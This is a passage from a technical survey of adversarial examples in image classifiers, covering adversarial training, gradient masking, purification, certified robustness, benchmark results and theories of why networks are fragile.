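Minimising this expression is adversarial training, with no attack to run, because the formula already contains the attack.

The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique of adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here sits inside the softplus, so it fades once the classifier has a comfortable margin. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 2. An image with a score y(w · x + b) of 3 has an ordinary loss of 0.05 and a worst-case loss of 0.31. At a score of 10, the worst-case loss is 0.0003. Weight decay of the same strength would add 2 to the loss in both cases. On a deep MNIST network, adversarial training worked with ε = 0.25, but when Goodfellow's team applied weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and training got stuck at over 5% error.

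Deep networks have no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues put their one-step attack, FGSM, into the training loss:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that training on perturbations recomputed against the current network reduced the error on FGSM-perturbed MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The trained network was still confident in its remaining wrong answers, at 81.4% on average. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error, which was 86.2% when every pixel moved by ±ε and 90.4% with uniform noise.

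This result is weak evidence of robustness because the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images alone. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images, 90.3% of unmodified ones, and 0.0% of those perturbed by the multi-step attack PGD. The network had learned to make FGSM's single step harmless, and perhaps even to infer the label from the perturbation, but it still misclassified the same images under other small perturbations.

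Their remedy was to state the goal as a min-max problem and take the inner half seriously. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, give it in the now standard form:

min over θ of Σ_i max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation the defender's. Training alternates between them:

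1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD against the current network to find a high-loss perturbation for each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images.
4. Move the weights downhill, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues had raised this concern, since the sign function has no useful derivative and training therefore cannot account for how the attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem largely resolves it. If δ is the unique perturbation that maximises the loss, the weight gradient at x + δ, with δ held fixed, equals the gradient of the maximum loss, because the change in δ has no first-order effect on the loss. In practice, PGD finds only a good local maximum,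 and most networks don't strictly meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, but the method still works.

Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, now lists the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack and 87.14% on unmodified images. Years of stronger attacks have lowered its robust accuracy by less than two points, which is rare for a defence of that period.

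Adversarial training requires more compute because every training step includes an attack. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unmodified images.

That loss of accuracy motivated TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. They split the error under attack into two parts: images the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but with the decision boundary less than ε away. TRADES gives each part its own term:

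L(x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the perturbed image have moved from those for the original. The second term penalises this change without using the true label, and β sets its weight. On RobustBench, a TRADES network of the same design as Mądry's has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. Compared with Mądry's network, ordinary errors rose from 12.9% of images to 15.1%, while errors due to a boundary that is too close fell from 43.1% to 31.8%.

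### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker, but small perturbations can still change the classifier's answer. Defensive distillation is the classic example. Papernot and colleagues trained a network with a softmax that divides every class score by a temperature T, such as 100, then trained a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. At test time they set T back to 1. They reported that this cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to 0.5%.

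A network trained at T = 100 has to learn scores about a hundred times larger than usual to produce ordinary probabilities, and the scores stay that large when T returns to 1. They make the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero, like the badly scaled scores that Croce and Hein describe, but they don't move the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses differences between class scores, and it succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation.

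In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. They sorted the causes of obfuscated gradients into three kinds, each with its own countermeasure.

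Some defences hinder gradient-based attacks because a step in the pipeline has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits that record which thresholds it exceeds. A tiny change in the pixel usually changes no bits, so the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the real encoding on the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 0%. For a blur or a compression step, even the identity function can serve as the approximation, because the output looks much like the input.

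Randomness is another cause. If a defence resizes or pads each image at random, the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Attackers counter this with expectation over transformation, the averaging method they also use for physical objects. They run the defence many times on the same image and average the gradients. Very long computations, such as a generative model that runs in a loop before the classifier, can also make gradients vanish or explode. The attackers got round these with a change of variables or, again, with BPDA.

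Of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, one was Mądry's. The other was also a form of adversarial training, though a much weaker one.

Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious. If a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the gradients are probably misleading. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else, so a failure means the attack is flawed. A one-step test can be very misleading, as it was for the network trained on FGSM images, which had 95.1% accuracy against a one-step attack and 0.0% against a multi-step one.

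AutoAttack catches much of this automatically, but RobustBench has corrected several of its results. One defence added a neural differential equation to an adversarially trained network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Perturbations transferred from the original network lowered that to 64.20%. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss surface discontinuous at many points. Its score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after more restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack and one restart of an ordinary gradient attack. Four defences near the bottom of the table score below 1.4%, including two from papers published at major conferences.

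MeanSparse (2024) takes a trained robust network and suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. Added to the best model on the leaderboard, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. The whole gain was due to masking, as an attack with BPDA cut accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without MeanSparse. The same happened with another base model, which had a robust accuracy of 71.07% on its own, 72.08% with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, and 68.94% with MeanSparse under BPDA.

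### Newer defences and automated tests

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It feeds a network the same image at several resolutions with random noise, takes predictions from intermediate layers as well as the last, and combines them by a rule that stops any single confident predictor from deciding the output. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, close to the best on the leaderboard. The perturbations that fooled the network also looked like the target class to people, which seemed to support the result.

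Later that year Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr found that both the randomness and the combining rule in this prominent defence severely masked gradients. It failed in much the same way as the defences in the ICLR study six years earlier. Standard adaptive techniques cut its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% or less on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% or less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

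In *DIGN* (November 2026), Ye, Wang and Zhou freeze the weights of a network trained with TRADES and insert small trainable modules before the activations. They train only these modules, on attacked images with Gaussian noise added. At test time they add noise again and smooth the image with a filter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 76.11% robust accuracy, compared with 46.99% for their TRADES baseline, and nearly the same clean accuracy, at 82.31%.

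Their explanation is that the input gradient changes direction almost completely from one noise sample to the next. An attacker has to choose a single perturbation for all samples, which can raise the average loss by at most ε‖E[g]‖₁ to first order, where E[g] is the gradient averaged over the noise. If the gradients were (1, 1) for half the samples and (−1, 1) for the other half, the average would be (0, 1), and the attacker would get half of what a separate perturbation for each sample could gain. This reduction is real protection. But the attacker also has to estimate the average, and with K samples the mean squared error is V/K, where V is the variance of the gradient. A large V means the attacker needs more samples, but it doesn't make the classifier any more robust, and an outside observer can't easily distinguish this effect from real protection.

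Ye and colleagues test their defence more thoroughly than most broken defences were, attacking the whole pipeline with exact gradients and averaging over the noise, but their results still call for caution. Without the noise at test time, the adapted network scores 37.38%, well below ordinary TRADES, so the result depends almost entirely on the randomness. Before they add the filter, accuracy drops as the attacker averages over more samples. Their ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers accuracy only from 82.31% to 82.22%, which could mean that the attack failed. Their version of AutoAttack for random models uses two of the four usual attacks. The 76.11% is therefore not comparable with the RobustBench leaderboard, which restricts defences that rely on randomness or on optimisation at test time because these often only make particular attacks fail.

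Adapting an attack to each new defence takes expert time, and there are far more defences than experts willing to break them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can do this work. An agent receives the code of a published defence and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. The agent that did best on defences written as teaching exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. An agent built on a stronger model broke 21% of the real defences, though only 54% of the exercises. Research code is messy, and an agent must first work out how to compute a gradient through it. These results are for models from early 2025 and should be read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

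Some routine checks don't need an agent. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates robustness testing and screens each model for gradient masking before the main attacks. One check compares white-box with black-box results, and another tests whether the attack has converged. These checks would catch the known symptoms of gradient masking, but testing defences such as DIGN still requires a person or an agent to design an attack for them.

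### Purifying or rejecting the input

Diffusion models gave new life to the idea of cleaning an image before classifying it. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and by removing noise a little at a time it can generate pictures from nothing. To purify an input x′, the defender first adds noise up to some level t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x′ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

where n is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The hope is that the added noise drowns the perturbation and that the model, which has only learned to produce natural images, doesn't put it back. The choice of t matters a good deal. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object along with it.

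In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using purification with an ordinary classifier. But purification is random and involves a very long computation, which are two of the three causes of obfuscated gradients. In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients and more averaging, and found robust accuracy roughly 20 points lower. On this evidence, purification helps, but less than good adversarial training does.

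Other purifiers don't use a diffusion model. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) instead rebuilds each image from a compressed representation. Under AutoAttack, it performs about as well as the best methods that use no extra training data. On CIFAR-100, putting the purifier in front of an already robust classifier raised robust accuracy by 5.12 points. AutoAttack doesn't adapt to a purifier, so a gain this large needs the same scrutiny as MeanSparse's.

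Detectors reject suspicious images without altering the ones they accept. Feature squeezing, for example, compresses and smooths a copy of the image and rejects the original if the prediction changes much. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in 2017 and evaded all of them, mainly by adding the detector to the attack's loss, so that the attack searched for images that were both misclassified and accepted.

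Tramèr later proved that detection cannot be much easier than robust classification. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts every original image and labels it correctly, and for every perturbation up to size ε either gives the right label or rejects. Given an image x′ within ε/2 of an original x, search all the points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and answer with its label. The search must succeed because x itself is such a point, and any point it finds lies within ε of x, so its label is right. This turns the detector into an ordinary classifier that is robust up to ε/2, although the search could take impossibly long. If a detector seems far more robust at 8/255 than any known classifier is at 4/255, it could be a breakthrough, but experience suggests that the evaluation is more likely to be wrong.

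### Certified robustness

Every figure so far depends on which attacks people have tried. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower these figures. A certificate removes this doubt for the images it covers.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It starts with the range that each pixel value can take and computes the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output of a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ must lie between −1.0 and 0. If the lowest possible score of the true class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the starting ranges can change the answer.

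Interval bounds ignore how neurons depend on each other. If x₁ has an interval of width 0.2, they give x₁ − x₁ a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. This excess width builds up with depth, so networks need special training to keep the intervals narrow, which lowers accuracy considerably. The one verified model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones, has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, only 0.4 percentage points above the provable figure. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states that such deterministic methods scale poorly to large models.

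Randomized smoothing scales much better because it never looks inside the network. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and answers with the most frequent label. If that label has probability p > ½ under the noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

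R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. With p = 0.6 it is only 0.13.

This holds because R is calculated for the worst possible f. Moving the image by r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The label loses votes fastest if the region where f assigns it ends in a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the cloud lies on the label's side of this boundary, the cloud's centre is σΦ⁻¹(p) from it. The label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, at r = R.

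Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the theorem with the runner-up's probability, p_b, as well: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)). If we know only that p_b is at most 1 − p_a, this reduces to the formula above.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate is statistical. Both groups classify 10,000 noisy copies of each image and use the votes to compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the votes are too close, the procedure abstains. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 10,000 the same label, the bound on p is only about 0.9993, which gives R ≈ 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.8, however robust the classifier is.

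More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with one pretrained classifier, Sun and colleagues measured 86.61% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 47.98% at σ = 1. At a radius of 1, however, σ = 0.25 certified no images, while σ = 1 certified 19.34%. They therefore let the noise level depend on the image. The theorem still holds as long as the level is constant throughout the certified ball, so they predict the level with a second smoothed model and certify that prediction too. On ImageNet, this method gives 60.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, with 74.0% clean accuracy.

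An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so most recent versions put a denoiser in front of it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with a single denoising step. This is similar to purification, but voting over many noise samples provides a guarantee. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser misestimates the noise and gives the classifier slightly unnatural images. They used a method similar to PGD to search for noise that makes this error most harmful to the classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 68% to 74%.

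Certificates from smoothing cannot be an effect of gradient masking, since they use no gradients. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and computing it is slow. Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing on a consumer graphics card. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) states that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks, and that it reduces accuracy on legitimate images.

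### The best scores as of late 2026

The field's main benchmark is CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows how robust accuracy on this benchmark has risen, based on RobustBench's April 2026 standings.

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
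| 2020 | Adversarial training with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | The same with 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | The same with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row shows the record, set by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked their model first in June 2026, and Bunzel found in July that the newest models on RobustBench dated from 2024. So the leaderboard has not changed for two years, though this may be partly because fewer people submit to it. An attacker can still fool the best model on a quarter of all images with changes that few viewers would notice.

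ImageNet results normally use half that budget, 4/255. The top RobustBench model in Bunzel's review has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. But it uses MeanSparse, and the 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high for the same reason as on CIFAR-10. The highest figure from any source is 71.0% under AutoAttack, with 83.9% clean accuracy, which Wang and colleagues report for a model outside that list. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. To limit the computation, they used small images and two-step attacks for most of the training, then finished with larger images and three-step attacks.

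Certified accuracy is usually compared at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% with a clean accuracy of 75.2%, and they list an older method, SmoothAdv, at 63.4% with a clean accuracy of 80.1%. Their comparison limits the classifier to a fairly small network. Huanran Chen and colleagues reported over 70% in 2024 by using a diffusion model itself as the classifier. At radius 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6%.

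Their 74% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, with 79% clean accuracy, is the best of these results, but it comes from only 100 test images. Sampling error alone is about four points either way, which is more than the three-point gap between this result and the 71% that Carlini and colleagues originally reported for their own method.

These certified figures look close to the empirical ones only because the budgets differ. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, not 8/255, and only a third of one 8-bit step on ImageNet. In a fairer comparison, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best model in Bunzel's review has 87.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, well above anything that smoothing has certified. The true figure may be slightly lower, because this is another MeanSparse model. For the images between the certified and empirical figures,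 no one has found a perturbation that works or proved that there is none.

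## The view that a near-linear response in many dimensions is the cause

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves networks so easy to fool. Early accounts blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation but disputed it.

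### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts from the precision of images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer when every pixel value moves by less than that. A linear classifier can't ignore such changes. Its score is w · x, and a perturbation r changes the score by w · r, whatever the image. If each value can move by at most ε, the largest possible change in the score is

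ε·Σ|w_i| = εmd

where m is the mean absolute weight and d is the number of pixel values. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the sum has d terms. In a large enough image, changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large change in the score.

Suppose a linear classifier whose weights are all +0.02 or −0.02 gives a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) a score of 1.5, where a positive score means "cat". With ε = 8/255, the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.0314 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by only 0.00063, but together they lower it by 1.93, to −0.43, and the label flips. Changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1 would move the score by only 0.02.

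If the signs are random instead, about half the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change is √3072 × 0.00063, or about 0.035. This is √d ≈ 55 times smaller than the aligned change, and far too small to flip the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers in general are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations, by a factor proportional to √d. The linear view therefore explains why random noise is harmless.

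A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the image contains other, much stronger signals. Goodfellow and colleagues called this effect "accidental steganography".

Deep networks are designed to be nearly linear. A ReLU, the most common activation function, passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. A maxout unit, which Goodfellow's team used in most of their experiments, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks built from S-shaped sigmoid functions work best in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. Engineers prefer these designs because they are easy to train, but on the linear view, the near-linearity that makes them easy to train also makes them vulnerable.

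### The evidence from trained networks

The success of the one-step fast gradient sign method was evidence for the linear view, since a single step works only if the gradient at the original image still predicts how the loss changes along that step. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an MNIST image of a 4 back and forth along the attack direction and plotted all ten class scores. The scores followed a few straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. This doesn't fit the earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space, though the plot covers only one image. If whole regions are misclassified, a perturbation only has to be large enough and loss-aligned, which helps explain why one made for one network often fools another.

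"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which is far from linear. It scores a class by how close the input is to a stored template, so its response falls as the input moves away from that template in any direction. At ε = 0.25 the fast gradient sign method fooled a shallow RBF network on 55.4% of MNIST images, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unmodified images. The maxout network was almost certain of its wrong answers. It also assigned more than half the probability to some digit on 98.35% of images of pure Gaussian noise, while the RBF network never did.

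These results link linearity more strongly to confident errors than to errors in general, because the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the perturbed images. The RBF network is also not a practical alternative, since it generalises poorly. Goodfellow's team tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the perturbations had a high error on its training set.

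The linear view offers an explanation for why different models often agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they perturbed images to fool the maxout network, then gave the images it misclassified to a linear softmax classifier and to the RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. These figures depend heavily on how often each model was wrong. When only images that both models misclassified were counted, agreement with the maxout network rose to 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

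Choosing at random among nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, so both figures are high. The RBF figure complicates the linear explanation, but the RBF network also agreed with softmax on 53.6% of their shared errors, and Goodfellow's team took this as a sign that even the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. Some of the agreement may also arise because certain digits look alike. A 4 that no longer passes for a 4 may well look most like a 9 to any reasonable classifier, linear or not. The 30-point gap between softmax and the RBF network is therefore better evidence for the linear view than the 84.6% alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer.

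"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests the idea that the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging should remove. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starts, got 91.1% of images wrong when the attack targeted the whole ensemble. It still got 87.9% wrong when the attack targeted just one member, so the networks evidently shared most of their weakness.

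### How the effect grows with the size of the image

The damage, εmd, usually grows more slowly than d because larger inputs come with smaller weights. Designers set a neuron's initial weights to a typical size of 1/√d, where d is its number of inputs, so that its output stays on the same scale. Substituting m = 1/√d gives a change of ε√d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) made this correction to the original argument. For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 0.018, close to the weights in the example above. Going from CIFAR-10 to a 224×224 colour image multiplies d by 49 but the change in the score by only 7.

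Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation. They assumed uncorrelated weights of the standard size, independence between layers, and ReLUs that block half their inputs regardless of the weights. Under these assumptions, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows as √d in both fully connected and convolutional networks, so the first-order damage from an ℓ∞ attack does too. The theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.

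To check whether the growth persists after training, they then enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. After ordinary training, the gradient norm still grew as √d and networks with larger inputs were more vulnerable, though accuracy on unmodified images was the same at every size. Adversarial training reduced the growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it, but accuracy on unmodified images began to fall at about that strength.

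In another experiment, they trained networks of one design with six kinds of regularisation. Whichever kind they used, a network's average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable it was. This is good evidence that a first-order effect causes most of the vulnerability, at least for very small perturbations. The two experiments used budgets of 0.08% and 0.5% of the pixel range, compared with 3.1% for the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation is most accurate over short distances. Other researchers dispute whether resolution itself is the cause, since copying pixels adds no information to the image.

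### Theorems about random weights

Vulnerability at initialisation suggests that networks might be fragile by default. Mathematicians study this with a network that has random weights and a single output f(x), and take the sign of f(x) as its label. They ask how far an input has to move before the sign changes.

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image x with d values by the sign of f(x) = w · x. If w points in a random direction, only about 1/√d of the length of x lies along w, so |f(x)| is about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The margin, |f(x)|/‖w‖, is therefore about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and the margin is about 1.8% of the image's length. If the image's root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change averaging about 2.3 of the 255 steps per value is enough to flip the label.

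The same reasoning works for a nonlinear network if its gradient hardly changes over that distance. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that this holds for most random two-layer networks. When the input is scaled so that ‖x‖ = √d, the score and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient stays almost constant at all distances much smaller than √d. A single step of constant length along the gradient, or against it, therefore flips the sign of the score. The function may be very complicated farther away, but that doesn't affect the attack. For wide ReLU networks, the proof also shows that one fixed perturbation direction works for most inputs. Bubeck and colleagues described their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

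Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that adversarial perturbations exist for deep ReLU networks with random weights, but only if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof shows that the gradient can't become small anywhere near the input, but the gradient can still change direction, so the attack has to follow it continuously instead of taking one step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced the narrowing condition with a very mild condition on width and showed that one step is enough in deep networks. Montanari and Wu later removed the width condition.

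All of these results are for fully connected networks, whereas most image classifiers of the period were convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples also exist in random convolutional networks, but gave no way to find them. The proof relies on the geometry of rotations in many dimensions, not on near-linearity, so it supports the conclusion that these networks are fragile but not the linear explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) returned to the gradient argument and showed that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples in convolutional networks, at essentially the smallest possible distance.

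The table gives the conditions and guarantees, leaving out constant factors. Here d is the total number of input values.

| Theorem | Random network | Main conditions | Perturbation that flips the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU, constant depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the width of the one before | a path along the gradient of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
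| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, smooth activation or ReLU | width less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also at least about d·log²d | one gradient step of length ‖x‖/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU, constant depth | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step of length ‖x‖·√(log(1/δ)/d), with probability 1 − δ |
| Daniely | convolutional; ReLU with constant depth, or odd activations such as tanh with any depth | for ReLU, more channels than the logarithm of the input size | one exists within ‖x‖/√c, where c is the number of input channels (for ReLU, up to logarithmic factors) |
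| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation, constant depth | channels don't increase much from layer to layer, and outnumber the logarithm of the number of positions | one gradient step of length ‖x‖/√d, with probability 0.95, if most input values aren't close to 0 |

The conditions in the last two rows limit how well the results apply to real images. A colour image has three channels at any resolution, so Daniely's bound of ‖x‖/√c is more than half the image's norm. The 2026 theorem requires the number of input channels to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, and it limits how much the next layer can expand them. Ordinary image networks start from three channels and often expand them to dozens in the first layer, so the theorem doesn't clearly apply to them even before training. It also excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work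 for it.

Depth also limits the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. The constant in front of the perturbation size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for a network with dozens of layers. They also proved that if the depth grows fast enough with d, a random network computes a nearly constant function, which leaves no adversarial examples to find.

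### From random weights to trained ones

The theorems show that, for any input fixed in advance, most networks of these designs are already fragile, even without bad data, overfitting or a flaw in the training procedure. If a trained network is robust, it must therefore have become so through training.

Theorems about networks with random weights don't show that trained networks are fragile. Training picks out a tiny set of weight settings, and a theorem that holds with probability close to 1 over random weights can fail for all of them. Adversarially trained networks such as Mądry's are exceptions, although they have the same kind of architecture as networks that have zero accuracy under attack.

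A flipped sign also means something different in a random network than in a trained one, because a random network has learned nothing about its input and neither label is right. Its score is small compared with its gradient because its weights have no relation to x. Training is meant to change this by giving each image a score well on the correct side of zero. The margin then depends on whether training raises the score faster than the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones.

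Some evidence suggests that part of it survives training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long, where the theory for random weights predicts a length of about one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradient norms fall on the training images but rise on the test images, and that the gap grows as √d. They suggested that networks may tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training points.

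Proofs for trained networks exist only for simple cases. Daniely cites Vardi and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues, who proved that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. These proofs need strong assumptions about the data, such as training points that are nearly at right angles to each other or lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Feature compression

The linear explanation compares the worst perturbation with a random one. Gao, Lu and colleagues object in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024, presented at ICLR in 2026) that almost every classifier, including the best possible one, has a gap between the two. They instead compare a network's worst case with that of an optimal classifier.

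The simplest example has d classes, each with a single point whose d coordinates are independent standard Gaussian values. The points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any perturbation up to half that length, or about 39 for d = 3,072. If a linear network instead outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, the weight vector for each class must be at right angles to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction in the d-dimensional space. The class's own point has a length of about √d, or 55, but its component along this direction is only about 1. The class's output depends only on this component, so an attacker needs to change only it and, to make a particular rival class win, one more. The bound on the perturbation averages about 3, however large d is, so robustness is only about 1/√d of the best possible.

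Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. Both classifiers tolerate random perturbations about √d times as long as the worst ones, so the ratio of 55 in the worked example above doesn't explain why one classifier is so much more fragile than the other. Linearity doesn't explain it either. The nearest-point classifier picks the class with the highest value of x_i · x − ‖x_i‖²/2, where x_i is the class's point, which is a linear score plus a constant. Two linear classifiers can therefore label every original point correctly and still differ in robustness by a factor of order √d, depending on their weights. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the related objection that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples.

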